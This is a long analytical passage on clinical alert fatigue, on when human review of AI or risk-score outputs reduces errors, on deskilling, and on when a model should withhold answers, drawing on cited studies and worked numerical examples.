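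The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who averaged two more per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients and visits made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall further.

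Ancker and colleagues read these results as support for overload, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the effects suggests, because they compared clinicians with one another and those who get many reminders may differ in other ways. Overload also can't explain why clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted *more* reminders, by a factor of 1.91 for each extra drug alert. The researchers suspect a difference they had not measured, such as patients who take many drugs. Another unmeasured difference could have lowered acceptance in the results that seem to show overload.

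Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Some may have stopped reading the alerts, but others had presumably considered the warning the first time and saw no reason to change their minds.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only one reminder followed this pattern, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against desensitization, because the typical clinician was already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year. Clinicians already desensitized to reminders in general may accept a new one at a low but steady rate from its first day.

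Other evidence points toward desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some said they were anxious about alerts at first and then became complacent. A mistake might make them careful for a time, until the habit of clicking returned. Others complained that alerts took effort to interpret, which sounds more like overload. Both mechanisms are probably real, and an overloaded doctor has more reason to fall back on habit.

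### A name without a measure

For years, researchers have blamed alert fatigue for high override rates without agreeing on how to detect it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at doctors and other prescribers. Only one review gave criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Just three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

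Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences on how clinicians respond. By this definition, a doctor who overrides 92% of alerts is fatigued only if her rate of appropriate responses has fallen, for example because she used to catch most of the harmful orders and now misses them.

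The definition is untested. Applying it would take a lot of work, because someone has to judge which responses were appropriate. The result would also depend on when the baseline is taken. If a hospital has used a noisy system for ten years, its doctors may have stopped reading the alerts long ago, in which case their responses would already be poor and would show no further decline.

Comparing override rates across types of alert may help distinguish fatigue from other problems. A tired clinician would be expected to override all types at similar rates, whatever their relevance. If she dismisses one type much more than the rest, she may be misjudging that risk, or the alert may explain it badly. In that case, making the danger clearer might do more good than showing fewer alerts.

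It is also uncertain how much patients benefit when doctors follow alerts. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did. The odds of harmful interactions were 14% lower, but the 95% interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. Hospitals therefore can't assume that raising acceptance of alerts will make patients safer.

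### What redesign has achieved

One remedy is to interrupt doctors only for the most serious risks. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* summarizes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. When the software gave alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. This is stronger evidence than an acceptance rate because the trial measured which drugs patients received.

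Less evidence supports grading alerts by severity while still showing them all. Hussain and colleagues found no apparent increase in acceptance when alerts were graded, offered shortcuts for common corrections, or required doctors to give a reason for overriding them.

Care can also get worse when a hospital cuts the number of alerts. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes three attempts to fix a COVID-19 alert at the University of Rochester Medical Center. The alert reminded staff to order infection precautions when they opened the chart of a patient with possible symptoms. It interrupted them about 8,200 times a week, yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions ordered.

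The hospital first added a button that let staff who were not caring for the patient bypass the alert. The number of alerts rose, probably because the alert reappeared the next time those staff opened the chart. The hospital then required two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. This reduced interruptions, but the share of patients with the right precautions fell to 14%.

Finally, the hospital removed the pop-up from its emergency and inpatient areas. When a doctor there ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the software now added the precautions to the same order. Interruptions fell to 1,449 a week, and the share of patients with the right precautions rose to 61%. Other things changed at the hospital over those months, but the increase came soon after the switch.

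The new design in Rochester probably worked because the software prepared the order at the moment the doctor needed it, and she would have had to act to leave it out. The article calls the design passive, but an icon in the corner of a screen is passive too, and Newton and colleagues' junior doctors often failed to notice such things. Preparing the order in advance makes sense for an infection precaution, but if the order were for a risky drug, the same design could let the software decide the treatment.

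*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes AI tools built into clinical workflows from those that deliver passive alerts. One study it covers used machine learning to trigger nudges to clinicians, and the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

Sending alerts to a different person can also help. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that tracked later changes in the chart. Prescribers accepted about 39% of the advice that interrupted them in pop-ups and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Only seven of the studies tested an alternative to pop-ups, and four of those sent the alerts to pharmacists, who could then advise the prescriber. The researchers suggest that pharmacists deliver advice more politely than pop-ups do and filter out irrelevant warnings. If so, the system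 still produces false alerts, and pharmacists now dismiss them. This may be a good use of their expertise if they have the time.

Many false alerts occur because the rule doesn't use information already in the patient's record. For example, an allergy alert may appear even though the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explores how to use records of such tolerance to recognize these cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines warnings that a patient's genes may affect how they process a painkiller. Clinicians accepted these warnings more often when more than about 400 days had passed since the last prescription, so the paper suggests letting them "snooze" a warning for a year. That would remove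 many repeats, but nobody has yet tested it on these alerts. Language models may also help. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that adding one to a sepsis prediction tool made the tool's output more acceptable to clinicians without delaying antibiotics.

The simplest remedy is to turn bad alerts off. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examines about 1,500 different interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides from January through June 2023. The worst warned that nobody had verified which medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared about 303,000 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time.

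One of the 11 alerts originally helped infection-control administrators find patients who were not properly isolated. The hospital later extended it to bedside nurses, some of whom thought this was not their job. Overrides of the alert rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. A useful alert can become a nuisance when rules change, so someone has to keep checking it.

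Hospitals have reasons to keep poor alerts. About half of the interruptions at the Mayo Clinic related to regulation and compliance, and Hussain and colleagues note that patient safety groups may also press hospitals not to disable alerts. Turning off a warning can also be dangerous, and they cite a 1997 plane crash that happened after air traffic controllers disabled a low-altitude alarm because it gave so many false alarms.

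Removing the worst alerts doesn't solve the problem either. Staff still overrode about 75% of the Mayo Clinic's remaining alerts. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, when a hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

### AI tools that clinicians stop opening

Some newer AI systems avoid interrupting clinicians by waiting until they ask for help, but clinicians may then stop asking. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system that uses several large language models to suggest what to do for a patient. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one with the system and one without it.

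Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the trial. Bad advice can hardly explain the decline, since reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled suggestions clinically appropriate. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open the system also fell by 28%. If that effect held steady, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have only a 13% chance eight hours later.

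Yesil blames tiredness during shifts for the overall decline. Tiredness could explain why doctors used the system less at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but not why they used it less in the fourth week than in the first, unless the shifts were getting longer or harder. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or the doctors learned that the suggestions were sound but rarely contained anything they didn't already know. The odds that they would use the system were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology, which suggests that they were choosing the cases where they expected it to help.

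Clinicians do keep using some tools. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* covers AI Consult, a language-model tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health. Eight months after its introduction, clinicians were using it in 47% of visits. Some skipped it when they felt confident about a case. That is sensible if their confidence is justified, but if they are wrong, they miss advice that could correct them.

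### Ignored or obeyed

More accurate alerts would remove much of the reason to dismiss them, but they would also make automation bias more likely. Suppose a share *p* of a system's alerts is right. A doctor who never checks them will be wrong about a share *p* if she dismisses them all, or 1 − *p* if she accepts them all. Checking each alert carefully can therefore prevent at most the smaller of these two shares of mistakes. That is 8 mistakes per 100 alerts when 8% of alerts are right, 50 when 50% are right, and 2 when 98% are right. Checking can therefore prevent the most mistakes when about half of the alerts are right, and fewer as accuracy rises or falls from there.

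Judging alerts only by how often they are right treats every mistake as equally bad. A missed drug interaction may kill a patient, while a needless change of drug usually won't. It may therefore be worth checking every alert even if only 8% are right, but that is a lot to ask of a doctor who has already dismissed forty that day.

The conflict is sharpest for inexperienced doctors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that they benefit most from correct AI alerts and can be harmed most by incorrect ones. If the invented hospital cut its false alerts from 990 to 10 and still caught 90 harmful orders, its system would be far better, and 90 of every 100 alerts would be right. But its doctors would then have good reason to accept alerts without reading them, and if they did, ten patients would go without a drug they should have had.

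## Does giving a professional the last word improve decisions?

Professionals follow some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. A doctor who reviews a system's answers can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them, and her review helps patients only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

### When review helps

Suppose a system answers every case and a doctor checks each answer before it takes effect. The system errs at rate *e*. The doctor catches a share *d* of its errors and puts them right, but she also spoils a share *f* of its correct answers by changing them to wrong ones. The error rate after her review is

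e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than *e* only when

e × d > (1 − e) × f

A professional's review reduces errors only if she corrects more errors than she adds. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of cases, and a doctor corrects 30% of its errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In 100 cases, she corrects 3 of the 10 errors but adds 4.5 among the 90 correct answers. That leaves 11.5 cases wrong, compared with 10 without her review. To break even, she could change no more than 3 of the 90 correct answers, or 3.3%.

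Dividing both sides shows how selective she has to be: *d*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*.

| System's error rate | How many times larger *d* must be than *f* | Break-even *f* if she catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 12.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.6% |

A doctor who corrects 30% of a system's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers improves the results if the system errs in more than about one case in seven, and worsens them if it errs less often. If the hospital upgrades its software and she keeps working exactly as before, her review can start to add more errors than it removes.

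For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit a patient, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review helps when more than half of the overrides are right, whatever the system's error rate. Decisions with many possible answers are more complicated, because an override can also replace one wrong answer with another.

The condition also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In the example, the doctor corrects 3 errors and adds 4.5, so her review is still worth having if the errors she corrects are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as the ones she adds.

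The comparisons so far are between an AI system whose output a professional reviews and the same system used without review. Where the law or common sense rules out using the system without review, the realistic alternative is a doctor working without it. A reviewed system can be better than one of these alternatives and worse than the other.

### Experiments on people working with AI

The largest collection of experiments is in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations so that it could combine results from tasks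 scored in different ways.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Using only the stronger of the two would therefore have given better results than combining them.

The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 but better than people alone by 0.74.

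Vaccaro and colleagues describe one group of experiments that shows the split with everything else held fairly constant. Participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the review condition, errors with the birds fell from 27 per 100 to 10, so people must have caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31, so people must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they caught any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. This fits the figures, though the researchers did not test it directly.

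There are reasons to be cautious about the pooled numbers. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital, and many participants were students or people doing small paid tasks online. Comparing the combination with the better of two scores also biases the test slightly against the combination, because one of the two will sometimes be better by luck. The experiments are old by the standards of the field, and AI has since become much more accurate, so a person's involvement presumably now reduces accuracy on more tasks.

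The pattern looks similar in medicine. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* analyzes 52 clinical studies, in which AI often improved clinicians' performance but the pair rarely did as well as their separate strengths would allow. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they judged the case themselves first. This is compatible with the evidence that doctors defer more to advice they see first. Deferring to a system raises accuracy if the system is usually right, even though it makes the doctor less useful as a check.

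Trained professionals do not always benefit from AI's help. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes experiments in which Alex Moehring gave radiologists and fact-checkers AI assistance, with disappointing results.

### AI that diagnoses better than doctors

As AI systems become more accurate than professionals, human review gets harder to justify on accuracy alone. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the findings before settling on an answer. It was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

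The gap probably overstates the system's lead over the care such patients would actually get. In *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 박 (2026) reports TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the cases were also simulations and that the results did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

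The study compared AI with physicians but did not test physicians as reviewers of the AI's answers. It therefore gives a value for *e*, 17% on the hard cases, but none for *d* or *f*. At that error rate, a doctor who caught 30% of the errors would help as long as she changed no more than about 6% of the correct answers to wrong ones. Physicians who solve only 36% of the cases themselves could still be useful reviewers, because recognizing a bad diagnosis can be much easier than finding a good one. A single finding that doesn't fit may be enough. But a doctor may also reject a correct diagnosis of a rare disease because she has never seen the disease.

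NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a test in which a model beat doctors at diagnosis. None of the researchers involved thought the findings supported replacing doctors, and they called for trials that follow patients forward in time. One of them, Rodman, conceded that the model would probably have done less well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in the hospital. A system that outperforms doctors on one kind of patient may therefore not do so on another.

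### A judge and a risk score

Field studies outside medicine do test what happens when a professional has the last word. One is the Dane County, Wisconsin, trial of a pretrial risk score mentioned earlier. Ben-Michael analyzes 1,891 of its cases. A formula rated each arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

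The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 24.5% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation therefore influenced some decisions, but it did not measurably change the judge's error rate.

Estimating how the score would have done alone is harder, because nobody can observe what a person held on bail would have done if released. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that the missing outcomes would allow. Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would clearly have led to more needless bail. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%, with or without the advice.

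Whether the judge or the score decides better also depends on how bad a needless bail is compared with a wrongful release. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the data favor the judge when a needless bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. If the aim is to prevent new violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better, and they don't favor the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

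Giving the judge the last word led to better decisions than following the score alone would have. A harsh score is easy to improve on because most disagreements will be cases where it recommends bail for someone who would have caused no trouble, and the judge's overrides were mostly toward leniency. But seeing the recommendations did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions about which ones to override.

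These are interim results for a simple formula, based on about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them mainly as an illustration of their method. They also tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same inputs and found it too harsh as well. That result is weak evidence about how a current model would perform with access to the whole case file.

A score can also change who gets bail without changing how often the judge is right. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men it rated as risky. Dyevre finds that researchers still know little about how such responses vary between judges.

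### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that professionals can catch a system's errors in practice comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combines hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labeled investigation "mandatory" for cases with the highest predicted risk of removal from the home, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating.

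The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some records as zeros and showing workers wrong scores. Doing this deliberately as an experiment would have been unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 reports from before and after the county began using the tool.

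The workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices moved closer to its scores. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers did not follow the score blindly. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one shown, compared with about 30% of the rest. A worker who looked only at the score shown could not have told the two groups apart. Visits to the families supported these choices. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the reports with understated scores and for 15% of the others in the same range.

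The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and about a third of the correct ones. If every override of a correct label was an error, reviewing these labels would have corrected more errors than it caused only if more than about 40% of the labels were wrong.

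But that assumption is doubtful, because the score measured risk, while the workers had to decide whether an investigation was worthwhile. That also depended on what the caller said and whether someone had visited the family recently, so closing a correctly labeled case may have been a good decision. The same problem affects any attempt to measure *f* by treating the system's intended output as the truth.

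De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the workers' continued access to the calls and the original records. Workers could still find a past investigation that the tool had counted as zero. The tool also showed no breakdown of its inputs. A breakdown might have revealed the fault sooner, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the records at all.

### Loss of skill

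The hotline workers also had the advantage of learning to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would catch as many errors. If practice with a tool erodes the skill needed to check it, *d* will fall, and the review condition will become harder to meet just as the system improves. With a 10% error rate, a doctor whose catch rate falls from 30% to 20% can spoil only 2.2% of correct answers before her review does more harm than good, down from 3.3%.

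Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centers had introduced an AI system that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centers introduced the system with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

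The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but its cause is unclear. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed at the centers could be responsible. The patients may have differed, and the doctors did considerably more colonoscopies in the later period, which could have made them hurry.

Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively without it. That would hurt patients just as much when the system is off, but a reminder or a few unaided sessions might fix it quickly, whereas lost skill would take retraining. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practiced thousands of times. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then have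 them all work unaided.

A doctor's loss of unaided skill does not always harm patients. If the system is always on, and the doctor and system together find more cancers than the doctor used to find alone, patients are better off. The loss matters when the system fails, or when hospitals justify using it by saying that a skilled doctor is checking its work. It could matter most for trainees, who may never acquire the skill.

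### Reasons other than accuracy

Some people would keep a person in charge even if human review made decisions somewhat less accurate. They cite values, legitimacy, accountability and information that isn't in the record.

The argument that professionals have information the system lacks is a claim about accuracy, so the review condition applies to it. There is good evidence that they do have such information. Hotline workers heard the calls, and the doctors treating patients with bleeding evidently noticed things that the risk score left out. But a doctor who sees that a patient is pale could type this into the system and let it revise its estimate. Having this information is a reason to let her contribute, and it justifies leaving her the decision only when nobody could have foreseen what would matter or there is no time to enter it. The argument will probably weaken as systems take in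 speech, images and full medical histories.

The need for value judgments is a stronger reason to give a professional the last word. The Dane County figures show that nobody can say who decides better without first deciding how bad unnecessary bail is, and a prediction model can't settle that. Still, a legislature or a hospital board can settle such questions once by setting the threshold at which the system recommends bail or admission. This would also treat similar people alike, which individual judges may not. Deciding case by case makes more sense when the relevant values differ between cases. For example, patients differ on whether they would accept a small risk of bleeding in order to sleep at home, so somebody has to ask them.

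Legitimacy is a separate reason to give a professional the last word, and it doesn't depend on error rates. A defendant may be owed a hearing before a person who can listen and be persuaded, however accurate the formula is. But a judge who approved every recommendation would offer only the appearance of a hearing. The judge in Dane County departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, so a defendant there had some real chance of changing the outcome. Having a person make the decision also doesn't guarantee that people will accept it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on families' views of child-welfare algorithms, in which distrust of the agency and the way staff communicated risk both affected whether people felt fairly treated.

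Accountability is the weakest of these reasons for having a professional decide every case. A hospital or a manufacturer can answer for a system's mistakes too. The argument would be stronger if accountability made people check more carefully, but the evidence is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work in which accountability reduced automation bias, but in the cockpit experiments, making pilots accountable had no significant effect. It is also unfair to blame a doctor for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

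These reasons can justify accepting some extra errors, and the review condition helps to show how many. In the example at the start, giving the doctor the last word led to 1.5 additional errors per 100 cases, or 150 a year in a hospital with 10,000 cases. A court might reasonably accept that error rate in exchange for a judge who listens. The same rate is much harder to defend for routine scans, where patients mostly want the right answer.

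### Dividing the work

The rival position is that the person and the AI should do different parts of a task instead of both making the same decision. MIT Sloan, where Malone works, draws the lesson from the pooled experiments that people and AI should each do what they do best. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then chose between them. Vaccaro and colleagues think the results might have been better if the AI had done only the parts of the task it was clearly better at. For example, a system might estimate the chance that a patient will bleed again, and the doctor and patient would decide whether that chance is acceptable.

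Assigning separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance is sensible, but only 3 of the 106 experiments did so. They showed an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations over whichever did better alone, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a substantial loss.

The work can also be divided by case, which gives more encouraging results. Suppose the same system makes 10 errors per 100 cases, with 2 errors in 80 easy cases and 8 in 20 hard ones. The doctor still catches 30% of errors and changes 5% of correct answers to wrong ones.

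| Cases the doctor reviews | Errors in 80 easy cases | Errors in 20 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All | 5.3 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Only the hard ones | 2 | 6.2 | 8.2 |

Nearly all the harm the professional did came from the easy cases, where the system made few errors for her to catch and many correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn. Limiting her review to the hard cases turns the net loss into a gain, even if neither she nor the system becomes more skilled. But the system then decides the easy cases alone, and someone has to be able to tell in advance which cases are easy.

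## When should a model withhold its answer?

Sending a doctor only the hard cases works if the system can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong and abstain on those. Someone has to choose how high an answer's chance of being right must be before the system gives it.

### Chow's rule

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, trace the standard rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and referring the case to a person costs 0.2. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average. The model should therefore answer only when

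1 − p < 0.2, or p > 0.8

If referring a case to a person is as bad as 0.2 errors, a model should answer when its probability of being correct, *p*, is 0.9, because answering then adds only 0.1 expected errors. At *p* = 0.7, answering adds 0.3, so the case should go to a person. In general, the model should withhold its answer when *p* is below 1 minus the number of errors that a referral is as bad as, which here is 0.8.

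That cost has to include the person's mistakes as well as her time. If a doctor's time costs 0.05 and she gets 15% of the referred cases wrong, a referral costs 0.2. Ruggieri and Pugnana warn that this cost is hard to set and depends heavily on the setting. A hospital that can't agree on a cost can instead set the highest error rate it will accept and let the system answer as many cases as possible within that limit. Or it can refer the share of cases its staff have time for and minimize errors on the rest.

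The rule changes when some errors are worse than others. Suppose sending home a patient with a serious bleed carries a penalty of 1, a needless admission carries 0.3, and a referral still carries 0.2. The system should then discharge patients whose risk of a serious bleed is below 20%, admit those above 33%, and refer the ones in between. If both errors carry a penalty of 1, it should refer every patient whose risk is between 20% and 80%.

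Researchers who test language models often express the same rule in points. A right answer gets 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and no answer gets 0. Answering then raises the expected score when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 4 points again gives a threshold of 0.8, and a penalty of 100 gives about 0.99.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a model with a threshold performs. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. Here are ten invented patients, sorted by the model's confidence.

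| Patient | Confidence | Model's answer | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Right | Given | Given |
| 2 | 0.96 | Right | Given | Given |
| 3 | 0.93 | Right | Given | Given |
| 4 | 0.91 | Right | Given | Given |
| 5 | 0.87 | Right | Given | Given |
| 6 | 0.83 | Right | Given | Given |
| 7 | 0.74 | Wrong | Withheld | Given |
| 8 | 0.68 | Right | Withheld | Given |
| 9 | 0.62 | Right | Withheld | Given |
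| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | Withheld | Withheld |

With a threshold of 0.6, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 1/9, or 11%. One error and one referral cost 1.2 in total. With a threshold of 0.8, coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 0, and the four referrals cost 0.8. Answering every case would cost 2. A stricter threshold of 0.9 would withhold two more right answers and bring the cost back up to 1.2. (The zero is partly luck, since the stated confidences imply about half an error in six such cases.)

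Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. In the example, the risk is 0 up to 60% coverage, then 14%, 12.5%, 11% and 20% when the model answers everything. The *area under the curve* is its average height, here about 0.058. A lower area means the model makes fewer errors or is better at ranking its wrong answers last. Ranking the same ten answers at random would give an area of 0.20 on average, and ranking both errors last would give 0.031.

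The curve matters because a single score can mislead. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed.

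### How overconfidence breaks the rule

Chow's rule needs *calibration*, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. If a calibrated model chooses from a fixed list of answers, the probability of its top answer is the best possible score for the rule, as Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No*.

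Suppose instead that a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers for 100 patients but is right about only 70 of them. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers all 100 and makes 30 errors, for a total loss of 30. Referring every patient, at a loss of 0.2 each, would have totaled 20, so the hospital would have been better off without the model. An underconfident model refers cases to the staff that it could have handled.

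The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model on past cases with known answers. If it was right in 70% of the cases where it stated 90% confidence, the system then treats 90% as 70%. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on trivia questions. They released an answer only if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold, and averaged the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With the raw confidence, the system answered 71.0% of the questions and got 35.7% of those wrong. After recalibration on 500 questions, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. Recalibration raised its score from below that of a system that never answers to above it.

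Recalibration moved the cutoff but did not change which answers the model was more confident about. So a model can be calibrated and still be no help in choosing which answers to withhold. A model that is right on 80% of patients and assigns 80% confidence to every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which patients need a doctor.

Calibration is also specific to a population. When Terven and colleagues used the recalibrated filter unchanged on a second set of questions, it released answers to 10.7% of them, and 63.6% of those answers were wrong. A hospital that buys a system calibrated on another hospital's patients takes a similar risk.

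Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. The evidence may be ambiguous, or the case may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Any decent model should report low confidence for a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases equally well. But a model trained only on adults may report high confidence for a child. A confidence threshold wouldn't withhold that prediction, so the system also needs to check how much each patient differs from those in its training data. They cite one system that withholds predictions for patients younger than any in its training data.

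### Lists of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a list that should contain the right one. Suppose a hospital wants the list to be right 90% of the time. It takes several hundred past patients with known diagnoses and records the probability that the model gave to each true diagnosis. In 90% of these patients, say, that probability was at least 0.15. For each new patient, the system then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. (Exact versions adjust this cutoff slightly for the number of past patients.)

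If the model gives a man who has vomited blood a 70% chance of an ulcer, 20% of bleeding varices, 7% of a tear and 3% of cancer, the list contains ulcer and varices. The system can give a list with one diagnosis as its answer, but when the list is longer, it can abstain or show the doctor the whole list.

The guarantee is

P(the list contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the hospital chose, here 10%. It holds however bad the model is, because a bad model simply produces longer lists. But the new patients must come from the same population as the past ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling old and new patients together would make no statistical difference.

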